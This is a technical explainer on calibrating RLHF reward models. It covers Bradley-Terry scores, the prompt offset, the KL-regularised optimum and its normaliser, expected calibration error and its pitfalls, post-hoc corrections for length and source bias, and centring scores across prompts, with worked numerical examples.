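# Calibrating reward models and approximating the normaliser over open-ended text

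## What a reward score means and why it needs a normaliser

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of language models use these scores in two main ways. They can train the language model to write higher-scoring text, which is the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also leave the model unchanged, draw n responses to a prompt and return the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n selection.

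Reward scores have no fixed zero, so a 2 for one prompt and a 2 for another may mean quite different things. Calibration is the process of checking and correcting what the scores mean. Turning scores into probabilities over responses also requires a normaliser, or partition function, which is a sum over every response the language model could have written. For open-ended text, this sum has far too many terms to compute.

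### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The method in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is typical. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36 pairs). They then removed the final layer of a 6-billion-parameter language model, which predicts the next token, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the most common design is much the same, a language model with a small linear layer on top.

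Labellers disagree, though. In the InstructGPT work they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A training method therefore needs some account of how a difference in quality turns into a split vote, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x as

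P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 point means that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 3 points 95%. Put differently, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other.

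Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices likely. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

The formula rests on assumptions about annotators, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each of two responses and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different curve.) Under these assumptions, disagreement among annotators sets the unit of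 the score, so the same difference in quality produces a larger score gap when nearly all annotators agree than when they are split.

Sun and colleagues also point out that reward-modelling data are sparse. A response is typically compared with only one other response, once. In a public chatbot arena, by contrast, 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. With so little data on each response, the network can only score one sensibly by generalising from features that the response shares with others.

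### The prompt offset

Adding 5 to every score a trained reward model gives for one prompt changes neither its predicted preferences nor its loss. The predicted preference between two responses with scores r₁ and r₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), so the added 5s cancel. This constant is the prompt offset, and it can differ between prompts as long as all responses to the same prompt get the same one. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions imply identical preferences, for full rankings as well as for pairs.

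More data of the same kind would not help. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews a classical result on when Bradley-Terry scores can be recovered from comparisons among a fixed set of items. Roughly, a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other, and even then the scores are determined only up to one shared constant. Comparisons within prompts never connect one prompt to another, so each prompt's scores have their own undetermined constant.

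The network still outputs a definite level for each prompt. That level comes from initialisation and from whatever features the prompt shares with others, and no labeller gave evidence for it. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device. The InstructGPT team dealt with part of the problem by adding a bias to the reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. This single constant sets the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

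### The objective and its optimum

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a language model trained only to maximise its reward score would, at the optimum, write the single highest-scoring response every time, or one of a handful if there are ties. The paper stresses that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because the objective doesn't reward variety. Real reward models add another problem, because they are accurate only on text that resembles their training data.

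The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, the language model as it stood before this training. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever produces the responses.) The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. For a prompt x, the KL-regularised objective for a policy π is

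J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

E_π stands for the average over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over the same draws, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β·E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ].

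The bottom of that fraction is almost a probability distribution over responses. It is positive everywhere, but its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Now π_tilt is a proper distribution. Putting it back into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_tilt).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when π = π_tilt. This tilted policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The objective's maximum is β log Z(x), which *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as a theoretical ceiling on performance under the KL penalty.

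Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, the tilted policy is the posterior, and Z is the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to approximate a posterior that nobody can write down in full.

### Why nobody can add it up

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^94 different 20-token sequences. Responses often run to hundreds of tokens, and without a length limit the sum has infinitely many terms. Computing each term also requires a separate run of the reward model on a complete response.

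Ordinary language models normalise their probabilities over the same enormous set of texts one token at a time, summing 50,000 terms at each step. This doesn't work for the tilted distribution because the reward model scores whole responses. The correct tilted probability of the first word therefore depends on the rewards of every response that could start with it.

Z also differs from prompt to prompt, and it changes whenever the reward model, β or the reference policy changes. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the checkpoint that generated the training data as the reference, so every prompt's normaliser changes each time that checkpoint is updated.

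A change of notation makes the problem look more manageable. A sum weighted by π_ref is an average over responses drawn from π_ref, so

Z(x) = E_{y ~ π_ref}[exp(r(x, y)/β)].

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) defines the partition function directly in this form, with the current policy as the reference and τ in place of β. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z therefore depends on the responses only through their rewards. If the reference policy's answers to a tax question and to a request for a limerick have the same distribution of scores, the two prompts have the same Z, even though the texts have nothing in common. Z(x) is the moment generating function of the reference rewards, evaluated at 1/β. This replaces an impossible sum over texts with an average over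 the distribution of a single number, which one can try to estimate from samples, or compute exactly if that distribution is known.

### Four responses

Suppose the reference policy can give only four responses to some prompt, and set β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Probability × exp(r) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
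| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.293 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 3.428 | 1.000 |

The tilted policy writes D almost six times as often as the reference policy does, but its most common response is C, which has a lower reward than D and a higher probability under the reference policy. The average reward rises to 1.76 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.53, so the objective is 1.23, which equals log Z, as derived. Staying with the reference policy gives an average reward of 0.75 with no penalty. Always answering D gives a reward of 3 and a penalty of log(1/0.05), or 2.996, which leaves an objective of about 0.004.

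Lowering β shifts the tilted policy towards D, which gets 65% of the probability at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. D supplies the same shares of Z, though the reference policy writes D only one time in twenty. As β falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, β log Z rises from 1.23 to 1.72 to 2.70, and it approaches the maximum reward of 3 as β goes to zero. For very large β it falls towards the average reward, 0.75. Zhang gives an identity that holds for every β: β log Z equals the average reward under the reference policy plus β times KL(π_ref ‖ π_tilt). At β = 1 the two terms are 0.75 and 0.48. The average reward therefore underestimates β log Z by the KL term, unless all the rewards are equal.

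Adding 5 to all four rewards multiplies each exp(r) by exp(5), about 148, and raises Z from 3.43 to about 509. β log Z rises by exactly 5, from 1.23 to 6.23. The tilted probabilities stay at 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, because the factor of 148 appears in both the numerator and the normaliser. Every predicted preference also stays the same. The objective rises by 5 for every policy, so their ranking is unchanged.

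The shift also leaves r − β log Z unchanged. For D it was 3 − 1.23 and is now 8 − 6.23, both of which equal 1.77. Subtracting β log Z removes any offset in the reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it selects exactly one member from each family of equivalent reward functions.

Doubling all four rewards keeps their order but raises the predicted chance that D beats C from 73% to 88%. The tilted policy also changes, to the one that β = 0.5 gave before, because only the ratio r/β enters its formula. A reward model whose gaps are twice as wide as they should be therefore has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, even if nobody intended that.

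### Three things "calibrated" can mean

People who write about reward models use the word "calibrated" for at least three different requirements, and a set of scores can meet one while failing the others.

- **Correct preference probabilities.** If D leads C by 1 point, then D should win about 73 of 100 human judgements. Calibration error, in the usual sense, measures departures from this. It is a property of gaps. A single score has no probability attached to it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, and uses that need one, such as deciding whether a response is safe enough to release, need an extra layer that converts scores into probabilities.
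- **Scores comparable across prompts.** A 2 should mean the same thing on a tax question as on a limerick. *InfAlign* (2024) uses "reward calibration" in this sense, for replacing a score by its standing among reference responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **A correctly normalised distribution.** The probabilities implied by the scores should sum to 1. Matrenok and colleagues call r − β log Z the "calibrated target" for this reason.

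The four responses show that each of these can hold without the others. Adding a random offset to each prompt's rewards leaves the preference probabilities exactly right but makes comparisons across prompts meaningless. Replacing each reward with the share of reference responses that score no higher gives A to D values of 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. These values can be compared across prompts, but putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula wrongly gives D only a 51% chance of beating C. A reward model that is wrong about everything still has an exact normaliser, because computing Z correctly makes the distribution sum to 1 without making the rewards any more accurate.

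Best-of-n selection on one prompt needs none of the three. With n = 4 and the probabilities above, it returns D whenever at least one of the four draws is D, which happens 18.5% of the time. That figure would be the same if D's reward were 300 instead of 3, whereas the tilted policy at β = 1 would then produce D almost every time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) states the general property that applying any strictly increasing transformation to the rewards does not change the result. Sun and colleagues argue from the same fact that a reward model used to pick out good responses need not follow Bradley-Terry, since it only has to order them correctly. This holds within a prompt, but a rule such as "refuse whenever the best score is below 1" compares scores across prompts, so the prompt offset can decide the outcome.

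Reinforcement learning on the KL-regularised objective needs more than the order of the rewards, since the size of each gap between them, relative to β, determines how far the policy should move. It does not need Z, which is a constant in the objective and does not affect which policy is best. A large offset can still cause problems in practice. Rafailov and colleagues note that without the normalising term, the gradient estimates can have high variance, which makes training unstable.

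The normaliser becomes unavoidable when someone wants to fit a policy to absolute scores, one response at a time. Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted policy gives

β·log( π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β·log Z(x).

The left side is β times the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the response should become, and the right side is the target to fit. For C the target is 2 − 1.23 = 0.77, so the policy should write C 2.16 times as often as the reference does, which gives it a probability of 0.15 × 2.16 = 0.32, as in the table. With two responses to the same prompt, we can subtract one equation from the other to cancel Z, but with a single response Z remains. If we left it out, the target for C would be 2 and its probability would have to be 1.11, which is impossible because it exceeds 1.

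Smaller errors cause the same kind of problem. If the estimate of β log Z is too low by 0.5, the target probabilities sum to 1.65. No policy can match those targets, so the fit can only approximate them, and which responses gain probability as a result depends on which ones are in the training data. In practice, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* notes, the estimate usually has to come from the same few sampled responses the policy is training on, and any error in it affects every target for that prompt.

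## Testing and correcting preference probabilities

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 1-point lead into a predicted win rate of 73%. To check such predictions, we need human-judged comparisons that were not used to train the reward model. The test has four steps.

1. Score both responses in each comparison and convert the gap into a probability, σ(r₁ − r₂).
2. Sort the comparisons into bins by predicted probability.
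3. For each bin, work out the average prediction and the share of comparisons that the response actually won. A plot of the second against the first is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on its diagonal.
4. Average the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n)·|observed win rate in B_m − average prediction in B_m|,

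where |B_m| is the number of comparisons in bin m and n is the total.

Suppose a reward model scores the responses in 200 held-out comparisons. For each comparison, we record the model's predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so all predictions lie between 0.5 and 1.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction | Observed win rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
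| 0.50 to 0.67 | 80 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.12, or about 0.06. The model is overconfident in every bin, especially in the highest-confidence bin.

With only 200 comparisons, though, an ECE of 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Observed win rates fluctuate by chance, and ECE counts every fluctuation as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model with these predictions would get an ECE of about 0.04 on average. With 20,000 comparisons, that average drops to about 0.004. Using more bins raises it, because each bin holds fewer comparisons. For ten bins and 3,000 comparisons, a common benchmark size, it is roughly 0.01, so ECE differences smaller than that between two reward models are probably due to chance.

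### The pair-order trap

Preference datasets store each comparison as a chosen response and a rejected one, so measuring calibration on the predicted probability that the chosen response wins gives misleading results. The chosen response is the winner by definition, which makes the observed win rate 100% in every bin. Suppose a model always gives one response a 75% chance of winning and is right three times out of four. It is perfectly calibrated, but this method gives it an error of 0.375, because three quarters of its recorded predictions are 0.75 and the rest are 0.25, all measured against 1. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that only a model that is always certain and always right can reach zero error this way.

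The mistake can also make an overconfident model look better calibrated. For the 200 comparisons above, it gives an error of about 0.40. Multiplying all the scores by a huge number moves every prediction to 0 or 1 and lowers this error to 0.335. The correct ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.335, because a third of these extreme predictions are wrong.

To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose entering each comparison twice, once in each order. The label is 1 if the first response was chosen and 0 if the second was. Our 200 comparisons become 400 entries, the reliability diagram gains a mirror image below 0.5, and the ECE stays at 0.06. Using only the higher-scoring response's probability, as in the table, gives the same ECE with half the diagram.

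The number of bins should be even when the data include each comparison in both orders. With an odd number, the middle bin straddles 0.5 and contains both orders of each of its comparisons, so its average prediction and win rate are both exactly 0.5, however bad the model is. In the example, three equal bins from 0 to 1 would have lowered the ECE from 0.060 to 0.048 for this reason alone.

Some early measurements need checking for the trap. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) computed ECE with ten bins for reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, and reported that better-calibrated reward models were associated with better-aligned language models. The paper's written definition takes the chosen response's probability as the model's confidence. Unless the code handled the order of the responses differently, these ECE values are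 not comparable with later ones, and part of the reported relationship could reflect the reward models' accuracy and certainty rather than their calibration.

### Label noise

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training comparisons. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged comparisons, and tested calibration on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 with no swaps to 0.086 with 30% of the labels swapped, and the reward models still reached 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons.

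Noisier labels improved calibration because they shrink the score gaps. If 30% of labels are wrong, a response that everyone prefers wins only 70% of its training comparisons, and the best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The ranking of responses mostly stays the same, but the model becomes less certain, which helps if it was overconfident. A model that was already well calibrated would become underconfident, predicting 66% where the true rate is 90%.

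At 50% noise the labels carry no information, and all predictions collapse to about 0.5. If the test set includes each pair in both orders, half its labels are 1, so the ECE is close to zero. Shen and colleagues note that a trivial predictor can always reach zero this way. ECE therefore has to be reported with a second metric. The average training loss, −log of the probability given to the response that won, is a good choice because it penalises both vague predictions and confident wrong ones. It is about 0.635 for the example model and 0.693 for a model that always predicts 0.5, so it correctly ranks the constant predictor last.

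Noise in the test labels can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a careless annotator reverses 10% of the labels, a response with a true win rate of 90% appears to win only 82% of the time. Honest disagreement between annotators should not be treated as label noise, because the Bradley-Terry probability is supposed to predict it.

### Recent measurements

The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, which tests reward models that attach an uncertainty to each score. Its researchers trained four designs:

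- 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model
- 8 copies of a language model, each with its own lightweight set of trained weights (LoRA adapters)
- a single fine-tuned language model that computes each score 20 times, with different units switched off at random
- a linear scoring layer with a Bayesian estimate of its own error

The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets contained about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, considering only those with an ECE of at most 0.05, and then tested on RewardBench with each comparison in both orders.

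Each design gives a score and a margin on either side. The highest plausible win probability for y₁ over y₂ uses the top of y₁'s range and the bottom of y₂'s, and the lowest does the reverse. If the scores are 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5, the prediction is 73% and the bounds are σ(0) = 50% and σ(2) = 88%. A bound is wrong only when the observed win rate crosses it. In a bin whose upper bounds average 88%, a win rate of 85% counts as no error and 91% counts as an error of 0.03. Averaging these violations over bins gives the expected bound calibration error. The upper and lower versions are equal when the test set contains each pair in both orders, because an upper bound of 88% on one response's chance of winning is also a lower bound of 12% on the other's.

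ECE on RewardBench typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. Most of the designs were similarly calibrated, but the 20-network ensemble's bound error rose sharply when it was built on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. Smaller models made many predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the rest. The ECE ceiling of 0.10 on RewardBench is twice the 0.05 allowed during selection. This is consistent with some loss of calibration on new data, but comparing ceilings doesn't show how much the average error changed.

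A model can get a low bound error by giving very wide, uninformative bounds that would never be crossed. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the ranges of the two responses do not overlap, and how often the model is right when they don't. No design scored best on this combined measure in every case. The language model each design started from mattered more, and designs that keep it fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

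The prompt offset also causes a problem for ensembles. Adding 5 to all of one member's scores leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the members appear to disagree, which needlessly widens the ranges. *RewardUQ* includes a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

A second recent result measures something different from the first, though its improvement looks larger. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for nine ratings, taken from the language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. A further training method uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to push responses into the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. On RewardBench, the untrained 32-billion-parameter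 base model had an ECE of 26.72%, the ordinal model 10.62%, and the ordinal model with quality labels 5.18%.

These figures compare the predicted quality tier of a single response with a label that GPT-4o and humans checked. They are not errors in pairwise win probabilities, so the 5.18% here can't be compared directly with the 0.05 in *RewardUQ*. The final improvement, from 10.62% to 5.18%, also came from training on the same three tiers that the test uses. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its two overall accuracy scores because of known data contamination, so the calibration result on that benchmark should be treated with caution too.

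Testing such a model on pairs requires a rule for ties. If all nine ratings are equally likely for both responses, each response beats the other 44% of the time and they tie 11% of the time, so the two win probabilities do not sum to 1. The simplest fix is to give each response half of the tie probability.

### Temperature and isotonic regression

The corrections differ in what they require and in whether they can change how responses are ranked or only how certain the predictions are.

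| Correction | What it needs | Can it change which response scores highest? |
|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | A few thousand judged comparisons | No |
| Isotonic regression | More judged comparisons, spread over the range of gaps | No |
| Removal of length bias | Thousands of scored responses, no human judgements | Yes |
| Offset from Chatbot Arena ratings | Two rated language models, their responses to the same prompts, retraining | Yes |

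We can correct the probabilities by dividing every score gap by a temperature T, which gives σ((r₁ − r₂)/T). Values of T above 1 make the predictions less certain. We choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out comparisons, then measure the new ECE on a different held-out set. For the example above, the best T is about 1.6, assuming every comparison in a bin has the bin's average prediction. The three predictions change from 0.58, 0.75 and 0.92 to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.82, against observed rates of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.02, and the loss falls from 0.635 to 0.616. With 200 comparisons, the range for T within one standard error is 1.3 to 2.0, and with 5,000 it would narrow to 1.54 to 1.67.

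Dividing all scores by the same positive number keeps their order, so best-of-n returns the same response. Reinforcement learning does change, because the tilted policy depends on r/β, and dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. For the four responses A to D at β = 1, a temperature of T = 1.6 lowers the tilted policy's probability of D from 29% to 17%. Best-of-4 still returns D 18.5% of the time.

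A developer who has already tuned β by trial and error on the uncorrected scores gains little from this. The tuning has absorbed the temperature, and correcting the scores without retuning β would just hold the policy closer to the reference than intended. Temperature is more useful for carrying a value of β over from one reward model to another, or for adding the scores of two reward models with different units. (In a sum of two scores, rescaling one of them can change the best-of-n choice.)

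Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction that fits the best increasing step function from score gaps to win rates. The procedure sorts the comparisons by gap, and wherever a group with smaller gaps has a higher win rate than the next group, it merges the two and uses their average. Fitted to our three bins, it would return the observed rates of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, since they already increase. Including each pair in both orders ensures that its two win probabilities sum to 1. With few comparisons the steps follow noise, and flat steps give the same probability to quite different gaps.

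Isotonic regression produces corrected probabilities, but generally not corrected rewards. Suppose A leads B by 1.1 points and B leads C by 1.1, so A leads C by 2.2. The corrected win rates are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. But under Bradley-Terry, win rates of 0.70 for A over B and for B over C imply 0.84 for A over C, so no scores for A, B and C can produce all three corrected rates. Multiplying the gaps by a constant is the only increasing correction that avoids this conflict. Isotonic regression is therefore suitable for reporting win probabilities but a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning.

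Neither method can correct a wrong ranking or change the prompt offset, which cancels before the correction applies. The offset needs a different treatment, such as ranking each response against others for the same prompt.

### Correcting for length and for the source of a response

Some errors depend on features of the response, such as length, since many reward models favour long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. It estimates the bonus as the average score of responses of similar length, and subtracts it. Suppose a 2,000-character response scores 3.0 and an 800-character response scores 2.5. If responses of about those lengths average 2.2 and 1.4, the longer response's bonus is 0.8 points larger. The corrected gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the shorter response now scores higher.

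Choosing how close two lengths must be to count as "similar" is awkward, because a narrow window contains too few responses and a wide one blurs the curve. The preferred version fits a weighted straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses closer to that length, and then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. It needs no human judgements or training, and processes 300,000 scored responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

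Across 33 reward models, this version raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. Individual results ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. Despite the word "calibration" in the title, these scores measure accuracy, not ECE, so a model can rank responses better after the correction and still be overconfident.

The method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. Where longer answers are better, as when a full proof is compared with a sketch, the correction removes some of the score earned by quality along with the bias. The prompt offset can also distort the length curve, because the averages mix responses to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers have high offsets, the curve will rise even for a reward model with no length bias. Fitting the curve to score differences between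 responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) corrects reward models' bias towards particular language models. The paper compares reward scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Some language models, notably those trained on preference data, scored far higher than their Arena ratings justified.

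CHARM's correction uses the win rates implied by Arena ratings (Elo ratings, as in chess). A model rated 100 points below another should win 36% of the time. If the reward model gives the lower-rated model an average win probability of 80% over many prompts, CHARM looks for a single number to add to all of the lower-rated model's scores so that the average falls to 36%. If the score gap between the two models were the same on every prompt, this number would be about −1.96. The researchers then relabelled comparisons between the two models using the shifted scores, and trained the reward model further on the new labels. They used responses to 20,000 prompts.

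Five reward models went through this process. Skywork-Reward, which had the largest mismatch, improved from 69.9 to 71.5 on the RM-Bench benchmark and from 68.7 to 73.9 on its chat portion. Further training on the uncorrected labels left it at 70.0, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra data. The model with the smallest mismatch fell slightly, from 66.3 to 66.0. It is therefore worth measuring the mismatch first, which takes few resources.

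A single offset does not suit every kind of prompt. The mismatch varied from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning prompts to 0.89 on factual questions (where 0 is perfect agreement), and using separate offsets for six categories raised the RM-Bench score by a further 0.9 points. The offset also applies to a model's good and bad responses alike, so the retrained network may partly learn to recognise the penalised model's style. Before the correction, responses with emojis were chosen 2.4 times as often as they were rejected in the training comparisons; afterwards, the ratio was 0.6. Zhu and colleagues describe this as removing a bias, but the Arena ratings do not show that people dislike emojis to that extent.

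### Responses far from the test data

ECE is an average over the comparisons in the test set, so rare kinds of response hardly affect it. Suppose one kind appears in 0.5% of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a 95% chance of winning when the true rate is 20%. This adds at most 0.004 to the ECE, which is below the noise on most benchmarks. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour responses with high scores, so they can make this rare kind common. The ECE on the original test set would stay the same while the rewards became badly wrong for the text the system now writes. This is one way overoptimisation can happen.

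The CHARM results suggest that this is a practical concern. Of the five reward models that Zhu and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward had the highest accuracy on the difficult chat portion of RewardBench, 88.8%, but also the largest mismatch with Arena win rates, 0.64. The least accurate on that portion, at 58.1%, had the smallest mismatch, 0.16. For the correction, the researchers picked the language model that the scores overvalued most, a small one that had itself been through preference training. Five reward models are too few to establish a trend, and the mismatch is not an ECE. Still, Skywork-Reward made large errors on a particular model's responses despite having the best benchmark result.

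A low ECE can also hide errors within a bin. If half the comparisons in a bin have a true win rate of 90% and half have 50%, predicting 70% for all of them gives zero calibration error, but a selection method that favours the second half will produce fewer wins than predicted. Splitting the reliability diagram by prompt category, response length and source model will expose some of these cases. The most direct check for the rest is to collect new human comparisons on the responses that best-of-n returns or the trained policy writes, and run the same four steps on those.

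## Putting scores from different prompts on one scale

Because every prompt has its own offset, a reward model can get all preference probabilities right and still score a mediocre limerick above an excellent tax answer. Suppose the reference policy's four answers to a tax question score 1, 3, 4 and 6, and its four limericks score 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. A new response that scores 2.2 would be a poor tax answer but a good limerick. The table shows the effect of three corrections, starting with the one that changes the scores least.

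| New response | Score | Minus prompt mean | Then divided by standard deviation | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax answer | 2.2 | −1.3 | −0.72 | 0.25 |
| Better tax answer | 5.0 | +1.5 | +0.83 | 0.75 |
| Limerick | 2.2 | +0.2 | +0.89 | 0.75 |

Differences like these are large in real reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, that share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings.

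Best-of-n selection on a single prompt is unaffected, but three other uses of the scores are not.

- **Thresholds.** For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of the original HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be real, because the two datasets took their responses from different sources.
- **Averages.** If two language models answer the same prompts, the prompt offsets cancel when we compare their average scores. Prompts with widely spread scores still count for more, and if the prompts differ, the offsets don't cancel either.
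- **Sums of several reward models.** Offsets cancel within a prompt, but the reward model with the widest spread dominates the total.

### Subtracting the prompt's mean

Centring subtracts the average score of m reference responses to the same prompt:

centred score = r(x, y) − (1/m)·Σ_j r(x, y_j).

Estimating the mean reference score for each prompt requires generating and scoring m extra responses. If the reference scores have standard deviation s, the estimated mean has a standard error of s/√m, which is about 0.5 for s = 1.8 and m = 12. This error shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't change their order, but it can change which prompts pass a threshold.

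Centring takes almost no extra computation in reinforcement learning, because many algorithms already sample a group of G responses per prompt and can use the group's mean score. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes gradient estimates less noisy. The group mean does depend slightly on each response, but this only scales the expected gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the centred score is exactly (G − 1)/G times the difference between the response's score and the mean score of the other responses. For G = 4 the factor is 3/4, and a higher learning rate makes up for it.

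Centring can worsen the selection of training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward-model scores. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. Centring on twelve reference responses per prompt lowered the average for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, removing ones with average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31 and adding ones with averages of 2.65 to 2.92.

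The reason is that some prompts had better responses than others. About a quarter of the variation in these human ratings lay between prompts, and the reward models' average scores for a prompt correlated with its average rating (0.40 to 0.58). Centring removed this information along with the arbitrary part of the offset. Surprisingly, the three models trained only on comparisons lost more (0.15 to 0.33 points) than the three trained on ratings (0.07 to 0.15). Comparisons give no direct evidence of how good a prompt's responses are on average, but a network that learns to mark down factual errors will probably give low scores to all of a prompt's responses if they all contain errors.

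Centring is a safe default for policy gradients, but it needs checking against human ratings before it is used for thresholds or data selection. It is unclear how much the loss matters later on, since a preliminary experiment that fine-tuned language models on the two kinds of selection found no difference between them.

Where absolute ratings exist, the reward model can learn each prompt's level directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, but its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore have given a higher score to the model without the term, even though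 it selected worse responses.

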